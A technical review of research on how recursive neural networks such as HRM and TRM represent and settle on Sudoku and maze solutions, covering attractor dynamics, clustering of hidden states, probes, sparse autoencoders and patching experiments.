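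The persistent puzzles fit that description less well. For most of them, the hidden state was still changing substantially at step 512, so a typical failure in this TRM was a trajectory that never settled rather than one trapped at a wrong fixed point. HRM may behave differently, or 16 steps may have been too few to distinguish a trapped trajectory from one that had only paused.

Once a network solved a puzzle, its answer almost always stayed correct. The attention network solved 875 puzzles. It never lost the solution to 859 of them, and it had recovered the other 16 solutions by step 512. The MLP network kept all 919 of its solutions.

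### How stable a solved state is

To find out whether solved states are attractors, Krishna and colleagues measured how much one step enlarges a small displacement. They compared displacements along the trajectory's own direction with those in the direction that grows the most. A value below 1 means that the displacement shrinks. These are the medians for the attention network:

| Group | Along the trajectory, step 16 | Along the trajectory, step 512 | Largest in any direction, step 512 |
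|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.25 | 26.8 |
| Late | 2.28 | 0.31 | 26.9 |
| Persistent | 3.44 | 2.09 | 316.9 |

As Krishna and colleagues point out, the values along the trajectory approximate the ratio of each step size to the previous one, so they add little information beyond the step sizes. More surprisingly, some tiny displacements grow about 27-fold in a single step even in solved states (last column).

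Such growth can be temporary. For example, if a state has two numbers updated by a ← 0.5a + 10b and b ← 0.5b, both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every displacement eventually dies away. But raising b by 1 raises a by 10 after one iteration, and the effect on a takes fifteen iterations to fall below 0.01. TRM's solved states are similar in that the most amplified displacements lie almost entirely in y, while their effects appear mostly in z. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether the same mechanism causes the amplification in TRM.

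When they followed the displacements for longer, those along the most sensitive direction in the attention network shrank to about a tenth of their original size within 16 steps, as expected near an attractor. In the MLP network, they were still 1.9 times their original size, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.7. Its solved states may therefore be attractors to which nearby states return slowly, or they may be unstable in a few directions that the trajectory rarely takes. All these displacements were very small, so they don't show how large the basins are.

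### What an iteration axis can mean

When scores on a principal axis increase with iteration number, the axis could reflect progress on the task, a count of the iterations so far or the approach to an attractor. On most puzzles these go together, so the correlation with iteration number can't tell them apart. They make different predictions for two puzzles that the network solves at different times:

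| What the axis tracks | Scores at step 20, if one puzzle is solved at step 3 and the other at step 60 | Scores after the puzzle is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the puzzle | different | stay the same |
| Number of iterations | the same | keep changing at every step |
| Approach to an attractor | depend on each state's distance from its endpoint | change by smaller and smaller amounts |

The most useful measurement lines up trajectories by the step at which each puzzle is first solved, as Krishna and colleagues did with step sizes. If the axis tracks progress, puzzles solved early and late should have similar scores at the same number of steps before or after being solved. If it tracks the iteration count, their scores should match only when lined up by step number. Persistent puzzles serve as a control because their iteration count rises without their being solved.

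Another test is needed to tell whether the hidden state is counting iterations or approaching an attractor. HRM, TRM and Huginn do not receive the iteration number as an input, so any count must be in the hidden state. At an exact fixed point the state no longer changes, so it cannot keep counting. Before the state gets there, an analyst may be able to estimate the iteration number from the remaining distance to the fixed point, even if the network has no counter. The analyst can test for this by restarting the network on the same input from a state that has nearly settled. A counter that starts with the run would restart at a low value, whereas an estimate that reflects distance would start near its final value.

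This restart would also carry over any counter stored in the state, so an analyst relying on it alone could mistake a stored count for a distance. The analyst can also start runs at different distances from the same endpoint and compare their scores at the same iteration. Scores that vary with the distance indicate an approach to the attractor, while scores that rise by the same amount per iteration, whatever the distance, indicate a count.

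## How puzzle solvers arrange their hidden states by answer

All the cells of one puzzle at a given iteration share the same iteration number and puzzle difficulty, so neither can explain any groups their hidden states form. Those groups might instead reflect the digit in each cell, the cell's position or the constraints on it. Across puzzles, states at the same iteration might also differ by whether the network has solved the puzzle or will solve it later. The clearest evidence so far concerns digits.

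### Cells gather by digit and by path

Kamiya and colleagues studied three recursive networks, TRM, AKOrN and ItrSA++, on Sudoku-Extreme and on 30 × 30 mazes. AKOrN imitates coupled oscillators. Each cell's state consists of 128 small vectors of fixed length, which turn under the influence of the other cells. ItrSA++ repeats a self-attention block and, like TRM, updates a second state less often. The study doesn't cover HRM, and the team measured the arrangement of TRM's cells only in the answer state y.

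In one AKOrN run on a Sudoku, the hidden states of nearly every pair of blank cells had a cosine similarity close to 1 at iteration 50, when the grid was still wrong. By iteration 200, the network had solved the puzzle, and the similarity stayed close to 1 only between cells with the same digit. In a maze, the hidden states of cells on the path also separated from those of the other open cells, but less clearly.

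The researchers measured this separation with the cosine gap and the silhouette score. The cosine gap is the average cosine between cells with the same label minus the average between cells with different labels. The silhouette score used 1 minus the cosine as the distance. The labels were the network's final predictions, either digits or path cells, and the researchers left out the clues. They did not run a clustering algorithm, so the scores measure how well separated the digit groups are, not whether an algorithm would have found nine of them.

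In Sudoku, grouping by position can't explain well-separated digit groups. A completed grid contains each digit exactly once in every row, column and box, so a cell's digit gives no information about its row, column or box. This is approximately true when only the blank cells are included. In a maze, however, the cells of a path are neighbours, so a network that simply gave neighbouring cells similar states would seem, to some extent, to group them by path.

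### How well separation predicts a correct answer

Kamiya and colleagues ran each network on 2,000 Sudokus and 900 mazes to see whether separation distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For comparison, they also computed the AUROC using the network's confidence in its least certain cell as the score.

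| Task | Score | AKOrN | ItrSA++ | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Cosine gap | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Sudoku | Silhouette | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sudoku | Confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Maze | Cosine gap | 0.774 | 0.846 | 0.675 |
| Maze | Silhouette | 0.779 | 0.839 | 0.687 |
| Maze | Confidence | 0.788 | 0.822 | 0.607 |

On Sudoku, separation identifies solved puzzles almost perfectly, but so does confidence. The output head can hardly be confident of a 4 in one cell and a 7 in another if their states are nearly identical, so separation may be mostly another measure of confidence. The scores also come from the end of the run, so they don't show that separation can predict a solution before the network reaches it.

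In TRM's mazes, cells in y group by the answer the network gives, whether or not that answer is right. The median silhouette was 0.970 for correct paths and 0.968 for wrong ones. All 72 wrong answers had a silhouette of at least 0.5, and in 71 of them the network was confident about every cell.

### Pushing the cells apart

If separation helps a network reach the answer, increasing it during the run should raise accuracy. Kamiya and colleagues tested this with a method they call Readout Feedback, which leaves the weights unchanged. At each iteration, the output head turns the state of every blank cell i into a list of probabilities pᵢ. The method then pushes each pair of blank cells apart with a strength proportional to

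1 − pᵢ · pⱼ

If the network assigns probability 1 to a 7 in both cells, the strength is 0. If it assigns probability 1 to a 4 in one cell and a 7 in the other, the strength is 1. If it assigns equal probability to all nine digits in both cells, the strength is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, so undecided cells repel each other almost as much as cells with different digits. The push fades as the network becomes confident. In TRM, the probabilities come from y, but the push acts on z.

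These are the accuracies with and without feedback. AKOrN and ItrSA++ start from random states, so each made four attempts and kept the most confident answer.

| Network | Sudoku, without | Sudoku, with | Maze, without | Maze, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | 85.1% | 91.5% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| ItrSA++ | 78.0% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| TRM | 68.4% | 74.2% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Random pushes of the same size did clearly worse than feedback in three of the six cases, by 4 to 11 percentage points, so disturbance alone does not fully explain feedback's gains there. The researchers also tested feedback after removing the part of the push that changes the similarity between cells with different correct labels. Compared with an ordinary push of equal size, this lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points on Sudoku, and by 8.9 and 11.0 points on mazes for AKOrN and ItrSA++. Accuracy didn't change for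 TRM on mazes, where feedback had not helped.

It is harder to establish whether the cells need to separate by digit. When all blank cells repelled each other equally, regardless of prediction, TRM solved 74.7% of Sudokus and AKOrN 91.6%, as many as with feedback. This is only weak evidence that digits don't matter. Only about 10% of the cell pairs in a Sudoku share a predicted digit, so the two kinds of push are nearly the same, with a cosine above 0.99.

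Mazes provide a better test because about 68% of pairs in them share a predicted label. In longer runs with feedback, AKOrN found a correct path in 1,581 of 2,000 attempts and then lost it in 49. With equal repulsion, it found one in 1,590 attempts and then lost it in 181. ItrSA++ lost the path in 3 attempts with feedback and 34 with equal repulsion. Repulsion of any kind seems to help these networks reach an answer, while not repelling cells with the same label from each other helps them keep it.

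Making the groups tighter did not help. Pulling cells with similar predictions towards each other lowered TRM's accuracy on Sudoku from 68.4% without intervention to 56.9%. Pulling each cell towards the nearest k-means centre did not improve accuracy in any of the six cases. Nearly all the cells have similar states early in a run, so attraction probably keeps them similar.

Separation is not sufficient for a correct answer either, because feedback increased it in all six cases, even among puzzles that stayed wrong. The gains may also depend on which trained copy of a network is used. Each result in the table comes from a single trained copy. When Kamiya and colleagues applied one fixed setting to three separately trained copies of AKOrN, accuracy on Sudoku changed by +0.7, −4.2 and +0.1 points. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, feedback gave TRM no consistent gain.

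### What sparse autoencoders find in TRM

A clustering assigns each state to one group, but a cell that holds a 7 in row 3 could belong with the other 7s and with the rest of its row. A sparse autoencoder can represent both. It turns a hidden state h into a longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = V f + c

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the sum of the features. The penalty keeps most features at 0, so each state is rebuilt from a few directions in V. One feature might be active for 7s and another for row 3, and the cell in the example would activate both. The analyst still has to work out what each feature stands for, which carries the same risks as naming clusters.

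In *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on TRM's states as it solved Sudoku-Extreme. They found that TRM forms its first hypotheses early, and that the autoencoder features then settle into roughly periodic patterns, which mainly stabilise the answer rather than refine it.

The periodicity may simply come from TRM's update schedule. Like the layers of a looped language model, each update in a cycle can have its own fixed point, so states saved after every update would cycle even in a settled network. States saved once per outer step would not cycle, so comparing the two would show how much of the periodicity comes from the schedule.

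Efstathiou and Balwani also plotted TRM's trajectories on their principal axes. The trajectories diverged within the first few recursion steps and ended in different local minima, depending on where they started. Failed runs settled at a stable, high level of error and explored no further. Adding noise to the initial answer state and making more attempts freed many of these runs and brought an unmodified TRM close to the best published accuracy. The researchers conclude that TRM searches among attractors rather than refining its answer gradually.

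A network's error can stay stable while its state keeps changing, however, because the network can move between wrong grids that are about equally bad. In most of the lasting TRM failures that Krishna and colleagues followed, the state never settled. "Attractor" would then describe the region in which the state moves rather than a point where it stops.

### Noise, and the difference between solved and soon to be solved

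Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, tested how firmly TRM is stuck by adding random noise to the hidden state at every outer step. They ran one failed puzzle 100 times. In 92 runs the state stayed in the same region and the answer stayed wrong, while in the other 8 the state left that region and the answer was correct. These successes were easy to miss in smaller samples, with none in 5 runs and only one in 25.

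The researchers call such a region a "bad basin", meaning a part of the state space where a trajectory stays for several steps with similar accuracy. This definition is looser than that of an attractor's basin, since some of their trajectories lingered in a bad basin and then left it without noise, much like those in Ren and Liu's plots of HRM.

These trajectories also help to answer whether states group by eventual success. TRM's halting head estimates from y whether the current answer is correct. At the end of 100 runs, its raw output was about +6 for correct answers, a probability of almost 1, and about −6 for wrong ones. But puzzles that TRM solved late had negative scores while they were stuck, just like puzzles it never solved, and the score rose only at the step where the state escaped. The halting head therefore clearly separated solved from unsolved states, which training directly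 rewards, but did not visibly distinguish puzzles that TRM would solve later from those it wouldn't.

The halting head's score distinguishes correct answers well enough to be used to find them even when they are rare. On a validation set of pencil puzzles, choosing the run with the highest score raised accuracy from 80.0% with one noisy run to 94.6% with 100, while choosing the most common answer reached only 86.2%. So for many of these puzzles, TRM can reach the solution, but most of its noisy runs don't.

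### Changing the puzzle to remove a wrong answer

Changing the input can move the fixed points, as HRM's trouble with easy Sudokus suggested, whereas noise moves only the hidden state. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed the input to trained TRMs in two ways. They added a tentative digit to the puzzle as if it were a clue, or rewrote the puzzle in an equivalent form and translated the answer back. TRM restarted from its usual initial state each time, and an answer counted only if it solved the original puzzle.

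Comparing this method with extra steps and with noise shows how firmly TRM was stuck. In these results, a program checked every candidate answer, so a puzzle counts as solved if any candidate was right:

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | 86.0% | 91.6% |
| Many more steps | 98.2% | 91.6% |
| Noise | 98.3% | 92.4% |
| Changed inputs | 99.94% | 100.0% |

Extra steps alone solved most of the Sudokus that TRM had failed, so those runs cannot have been at attracting fixed points. They were unfinished, which agrees with Krishna and colleagues. For the failed mazes, extra steps solved none, adding noise solved very few, and changing the inputs solved almost all. This would be expected if TRM had settled on wrong paths, and it fits the confident, well-separated wrong answers that Kamiya and colleagues found in mazes.

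The kind of failure may depend on the training data as well as on whether the task is a Sudoku or a maze. When Sghaier and colleagues raised the number of outer steps from 16 to 1,600 on the pencil puzzles, which included Sudokus, validation accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 83.4%.

When a network succeeds after its input is changed, the cause may be the extra attempt rather than the removal of an attractor. Shi and colleagues give computer-assisted proofs that changing the input can remove a wrong attracting fixed point. The proofs concern small networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus, with the embedded input varied continuously. They show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it explains TRM's recovery on full-sized puzzles.

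### What TRM's two states hold

Most of this evidence concerns the answer, which the output head reads from y. The content of z is disputed. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets y as the current answer and z as the reasoning behind it. Her main evidence, described in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), comes from converting both states back into digits for a Sudoku. This gave the solved grid for y and digits unrelated to it for z. The paper adds that training penalises only the answer decoded from y, so z can take any form that helps to improve y.

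This test shows that z does not store the answer in the same form as y, but z may still contain the answer in another form. TRM updates y using only y and z, not the puzzle x, and y has the same initial value for every puzzle. Everything specific to the puzzle in the first update must therefore come from z, so z must already contain enough information to produce TRM's first answer in one more application of the network.

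*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* offers another explanation, in which y acts mainly as a regulariser, something that keeps the network from memorising its training puzzles. Because y changes only once per cycle and is the only route to the output, new results reach the answer slowly. To show that a second state is unnecessary, the paper introduces STRM, which has a single state s and one update:

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(norm(s) + x)

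Here norm rescales the state, and each of the 512 dimensions has its own rate a. A dimension with a = 1 keeps only the network's latest output, while one with the smallest rate, 1/49, averages over roughly the last 49 outputs. The output head reads only the slower half of the dimensions.

At its best point in training, STRM solved 92.1% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 88.3% for TRM under the same conditions. The ablations support the idea of regularisation. One state was evidently enough to fit the training puzzles, but without averaging the single-state network generalised poorly, solving 99.3% of the training puzzles and only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Letting the output head read all the dimensions lowered test accuracy at the end of training from 91.2% to 86.9%.

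These results concern accuracy in a different network, so they do not show what TRM stores in y. "Slow" also fits y only loosely, because y is a fresh output of the network rather than an average, and it can change abruptly, as it did when TRM solved Krishna and colleagues' late puzzles. The two explanations are also closer than they first appear, since the paper describes STRM's fast dimensions as working memory and its slow ones as compiling the answer. It remains unclear whether y and z contain different kinds of information or mostly the same information at different times.

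Neither side has made predictions about clusters, but their explanations suggest some:

| Measurement on blank cells | If z holds reasoning | If y is a delayed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in y | by the digit the network would output | by the digit the network would output |
| Groups in z | mainly by something else, such as which digits are still possible | by digit, before the same groups appear in y |
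| Agreement between clusterings of y and z | low | high, especially between y and a slightly earlier z |

Both explanations predict digit groups in y, so the measurements by Kamiya and colleagues can't distinguish them. Checking for digit groups in z could. Clustering suits this test better than decoding because it depends only on the distances between states. If z stored the digits along different directions from y, the output head would decode z into nonsense, but clustering would still find the digit groups.

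Every update of z takes y as an input, so z may group by digit after the puzzle is solved only because y does. The analyst should therefore compare the two states in the last few updates before the correct answer appears in y.

### Rows, columns and boxes in a one-pass transformer

The rules of Sudoku apply to rows, columns and boxes, so a network might organise its states around these units instead of single cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found this organisation in an ordinary transformer with eight layers and no loop. The model reads the clues as a sequence and writes out the solution one placement at a time, including wrong guesses that it later takes back. It solved 97.5% of the test puzzles.

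The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the marker that ends the list of clues. One set predicted the digit in each cell, with about 80% accuracy at best. Another predicted whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box (27 × 9 = 243 yes-or-no questions), and was always right in the middle layers. A third predicted which digits were still possible in each cell, and was always right in layers 4 to 6.

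The difference between the probes makes sense. A digit is possible in a blank cell only if the cell's row, column and box all lack it, so the 243 answers determine every candidate, but not where the digits are. For example, a cell can be blank even if its row, column and box all contain a 7, because these may be three different 7s in other cells.

The directions that the candidate probes learned show the same structure. Suppose the direction for "7 is possible here" is the sum of three directions, one each for the cell's row, column and box, and that these three are equally long and at right angles to each other. Then the directions for two cells that share only a row have one of three parts in common, so their cosine is 1/3. For two cells that share a row and a box, the cosine is 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65 for these cases, and almost 0 for cells that share nothing.

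They also tested whether the transformer uses these directions. In 300 puzzles, they changed the hidden state to indicate that the next digit was already in the target cell's row, column and box. The transformer's preferred placement changed in 99% of cases, which is strong evidence that it uses these directions.

The result doesn't carry over directly to TRM. The transformer's probes read a single vector that must encode the whole board, whereas TRM has a vector for every cell, which needs to encode only that cell's row, column and box. The transformer also predicts the next placement, while TRM revises the entire grid at once.

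Clustering might miss such a structure even if TRM had it. The answers to 243 yes-or-no questions can combine in so many ways that hardly any two boards would share them all, so the hidden states wouldn't form a compact group for each answer. Probes or a sparse autoencoder could still find every answer. A lack of clusters by constraint would therefore be weak evidence that a network doesn't represent constraints.

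Kamiya and colleagues use only predicted digits and path cells as labels, while Kniazev and Fijalkow use probes to compare digits with constraints. Neither study scores the same clusters against position, digit and constraint. Their results show that digits can separate the cells of a recursive solver, but not that digits matter more to the arrangement than position or constraint.

An analyst could compare all three in TRM by subtracting each iteration's average state, clustering the states of blank cells from many puzzles separately in y and z, and measuring how well the clusters agree with five labels: predicted digit, row, column, box and the set of digits still possible under the clues. Digit and row are nearly independent, so nine clusters that closely match one cannot also match the other. The set of possible digits always includes the correct digit, so the analyst should measure its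 agreement separately among cells with the same correct digit. If cells whose correct digit is 7 still divide according to which other digits their clues allow, the states contain information about constraints as well as the answer.

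## Whether the network uses the organisation that analysts find

A network can separate its hidden states by digit without ever using that separation. To claim that it computes with a variable, an analyst needs three premises:

1. The clusters, or the output of a probe, match the variable.
2. The match does not come from the input, from the probe itself or from a correlated variable.
3. Later computation reads the variable from these states.

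Agreement metrics and probe accuracy are evidence only that the hidden states match the organisation analysts describe. Controls are needed to rule out other explanations for the match. Only an intervention, which changes the states while the network runs, can test whether later computation uses that organisation.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The states match the variable | high agreement or probe accuracy on new puzzles | a constant answer scores as well |
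| The match has no simpler cause | the score falls when labels are random or shuffled within an iteration | raw inputs or an untrained network match as well |
| Later computation reads the variable | changing it alters later states or the output as predicted | changing it does no more than a random change of the same kind |

### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe multiplies a hidden state by a matrix and turns the result into a probability for each label. Because it trains on the labels, it can find a variable that clustering misses, such as one that lies along a direction of small variance. For the same reason, it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the state contains.

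Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word from its hidden state. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

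| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the larger one can memorise so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because the word is easier to identify from first-layer states.

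A high score on a control task can come partly from the hidden states rather than entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found 74.48% accuracy on random tags with a method that had appeared highly selective in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that the representation gives no help with random labels. Hidden states that make individual words easy to recognise also make random tags easier to learn.

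In a recursive network, iteration number can play the same role as word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in the written reasoning of two ordinary language models. Its probes predicted whether patching a hidden state would succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early in the text. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe could predict the labels only from position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they do not rely on position alone. An analyst of HRM could use both controls with outer steps in place of positions.

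Even when analysts correctly identify a pattern in the hidden states, recursion may not have produced it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI, two kinds of language model that feed their last hidden state back in as the next input several times before answering. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a breadth-first search from Coconut's states on a graph problem. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that had the same training curriculum but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the feedback. Removing the fed-back states barely changed Coconut's accuracy on the graph problem, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%, so whether a model uses these states can depend on the task.

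### What probes read in HRM

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on HRM's two states. For every Sudoku cell, one probe predicted whether the cell's current digit also appears elsewhere in the same row, and others did the same for columns and boxes. At the last outer step, the row probe on z_H was right for 88.3% of cells, the column probe for 87.8% and the box probe for 87.5%. The results for z_L were nearly the same.

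These accuracies are hard to interpret because the table of results does not give the score of a constant answer. If 12% of cells broke a rule, a probe that always answered "no violation" would be right 88% of the time. Another probe, which predicted whether each cell's digit was correct, reached 82.5%. HRM filled in 81.8% of cells correctly in a similar set of puzzles, so always answering "correct" would do almost as well as the probe.

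The same problem affects the finding that probes improve over the iterations. For mazes, a probe's accuracy at detecting from z_H whether there was a valid path rose from 84.6% at the first outer step to 95.7% at the last. Over the same steps, the share of mazes with a valid path rose from 24.7% to about 93%. Always giving the more common answer would therefore have been right about 75% of the time at the first step and 93% at the last, so the probe's lead over this baseline shrank from roughly 9 points to 3.

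The three violation probes also seem to detect much the same thing. Their weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.95 in z_H at the last step, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. HRM might represent "this cell conflicts with another" without separating rows from columns, or the probes might rely on some other sign of a problem in the cell. The probes' accuracy is therefore poor evidence that HRM tracks each rule separately.

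### Removing a direction

If HRM relies on the direction that a probe has found, removing that direction should impair its answers. Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The projection

z ← z − (zᵀŵ)ŵ

removes the part of z that lies along ŵ and leaves the rest alone. Take the state (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their product is 2.6, so the projection subtracts (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is at right angles to the direction. After this step, the probe receives the same value from every state and can no longer tell them apart.

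Rodrigues and Kang compared removing the probe directions with removing random directions. On Sudoku and mazes, removing the probe directions had close to zero effect, no more than removing random ones. They conclude that HRM need not depend on a variable that can be read with a probe.

That conclusion is right as a general warning, but the experiment gives only limited evidence about HRM. A random direction in 512 dimensions holds on average about 0.2% of a state's squared length, so removing it should do almost nothing. Removing the probe direction had a similar effect, which shows that HRM can work without that direction, but not that it never uses the variable. The result would be more informative with a positive control, such as removing the directions that the output head reads. Because the head has to read digits from z_H, this should change the answers, and the size of the change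 would show how sensitive the method is.

### Sparse features and a missing baseline

Rodrigues and Kang then looked for important features with a sparse autoencoder of 2,048 features. They encoded the state, set 50 features to zero, decoded the result and let HRM continue. If the most active features carried the computation, removing them should do more damage than removing 50 random ones:

| Network and task | 50 most active features | 50 random features |
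|---|---|---|
| HRM, Sudoku (cell accuracy) | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| HRM, mazes (valid paths) | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 (cell colours) | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| HRM retrained, usual method (Sudoku) | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| HRM retrained, full backpropagation (Sudoku) | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points, and none of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. HRM's usual training backpropagates through only the final updates of an outer step, and the last two rows test whether this prevents important features from forming. Full backpropagation covers all the updates within a step, though still not between steps. With full backpropagation, features seemed to matter far more, but the most active ones still mattered no more than random ones.

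Rodrigues and Kang take the ties as evidence that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state, but the autoencoder's statistics suggest a simpler explanation. Of the 2,048 features, 704 never became active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random sets came from the full list, a typical set of 50 would include only about 6 features that were active more often than this. Removing such a set should change very little, yet it lowered performance as much as removing the 50 most active features.

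The damage may therefore come mostly from replacing HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which happens in both conditions. This would explain why the two losses under full backpropagation agree to within 0.01 points, and why both conditions slightly improved ARC-AGI-2. An analyst could check this by encoding and decoding the state without removing any feature. Subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original state would be better still, because it keeps everything the autoencoder fails to copy.

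Results for other numbers of features on Sudoku add to the doubt. Removing the 16 most active features lowered the score by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for 16 random ones. With 32 features, both choices lowered it by about 12 points, but with 50 or 64 they lowered it by only about 4. Neither the number of features removed nor a constant copying error can explain that pattern.

Rodrigues and Kang also found that no feature represented a single property of a cell. Their test required a feature to correlate at least twice as strongly with one property as with any other. However, the properties included row, column and box violations, which are closely related. A feature that tracked violations in general would fail the test, because it would correlate about equally with all three.

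### Erasing and replacing whole states

Interventions on a whole state are cruder, but they had much larger effects in HRM. Rodrigues and Kang set z_H or z_L to zero at one or all outer steps, stopped a state from updating, and replaced it with the state from another puzzle. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes such a replacement as do(hₜ ← h̃ₜ), meaning that the analyst overwrites the state at step t and the network then computes all later steps with its own update rule.

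In Sudoku, erasing z_H at the first outer step lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 points, and erasing it at the last lowered it by 26.0, so HRM can rebuild much of z_H if enough steps remain. Erasing z_L at any single step lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. But erasing either state at every step lowered it by 19.3 points, to 62.5%, which is about what an ordinary transformer scored when it processed the puzzle only once (60% to 62%). Rodrigues and Kang describe z_L as a working buffer for Sudoku, which fits the single-step results, but z_L evidently has to persist at some point in the run.

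Replacing z_H had a far greater effect than erasing it. Using z_H from a donor puzzle lowered cell accuracy from 78.3% to 17.7% at step 4 (counting from 0) and to 11.6% at step 15. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11% of cells, so HRM was mostly giving an answer unrelated to its own puzzle. In the example that Rodrigues and Kang show, the answer moves towards the donor's constraints and overwrites some of the given digits. Using a donor z_L at the same steps lowered accuracy by 2.3 points or less.

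The step-4 result is especially good evidence that HRM uses z_H. A replacement at the last step would change the answer in any case, because the output head reads z_H. After step 4, HRM had eleven more outer steps and received the correct puzzle throughout, but it did not recover. The later steps must therefore have read and preserved the donor's information.

The two states have different roles in mazes:

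| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Maze, z_H | Maze, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Erase at one step | −6.8 to −26.0 | at most −1.0 | small until the last step, then −38.5 | at most −4.5 |
| Replace with a donor state | −60.6 at step 4, −66.7 at step 15 | −2.3 and −0.1 | little until the last step, then −26 | −43 to −56 |

The Sudoku columns give changes in cell accuracy, and the maze columns give changes in the share of valid paths. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the developing path in mazes, while z_H matters most when the network produces its answer. Probes would not have revealed this difference, because they predicted whether the path connected start and goal about as accurately from z_H (94.5%) as from z_L (92.3%).

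Another possible explanation for the maze result is that HRM receives conflicting information about the walls. HRM adds the embedded maze to every update of z_L, so a donor z_L brings in the donor's walls as well as its path. Using donors with the same walls but a different start and goal would distinguish between these explanations.

In Sudoku, stopping updates to z_H near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but stopping them at step 4 lowered it by only 2.0. Replacing z_H at step 2 with a later z_H from the same puzzle raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. These results suggest that z_H accumulates progress, although they do not show in what form.

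### Solved and failed runs on the principal axes

Rodrigues and Kang also averaged z_H over all cells in each of 200 Sudokus and plotted the trajectories on their first two principal axes, which accounted for 57% of the variance. The trajectories of the 93 solved puzzles ended in a compact cluster, and their updates shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09. The trajectories of the 107 unsolved puzzles stayed scattered and kept oscillating. In mazes, the first axis alone accounted for 70.6% of the variance, and most of the change came in the first update.

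A network with no internal signal for success could still produce a plot in which solved Sudokus cluster. If a cell's vector depended mainly on its digit, the averages over cells would nearly coincide for solved grids, because they all contain each digit equally often. Wrong grids contain the digits in unequal numbers, so their averages would scatter. To test for a success signal, an analyst could move the average of a failed run into the solved region and check whether the halting head's output or the later updates change.

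### How far a disturbance spreads

Patching can also show which cells influence one another. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* describes experiments that added random noise to the state of a single cell v and measured how much the state of every cell u changed, A(u, v). The locality score is the share of the total change that falls in a neighbourhood N(v):

L(v) = Σ over u in N(v) of A(u, v) / Σ over all u of A(u, v)

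The neighbourhood was the 3 × 3 box in Sudoku, the adjacent path cells in a maze and the connected object in ARC-AGI. These are the scores for disturbances within the high-level state, which is z_H in HRM and y in TRM:

| Task | HRM, expected by chance | HRM, measured | TRM, expected by chance | TRM, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.026 | 0.373 | 0.026 | 0.580 |
| Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.374 | 0.111 | 0.193 |
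| ARC-AGI | 0.384 | 0.619 | 0.314 | 0.754 |

In all six cases, effects within the high-level state were at least as local as those within the low-level state. This is evidence against the idea that the high-level state plans globally while the low-level state works out local details. The high-level state can still spread information over time. In TRM's mazes, the score fell from 0.580 within a cycle to 0.039 across cycles, which is close to chance.

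The neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell itself, so a cell that keeps much of its own disturbance will score as local even if the rest spreads evenly over the grid. In HRM's Sudokus, a cell that kept 30% of the total change and spread the rest evenly would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, almost exactly the measured value. For TRM, keeping about 10% would be enough to match the measured value.

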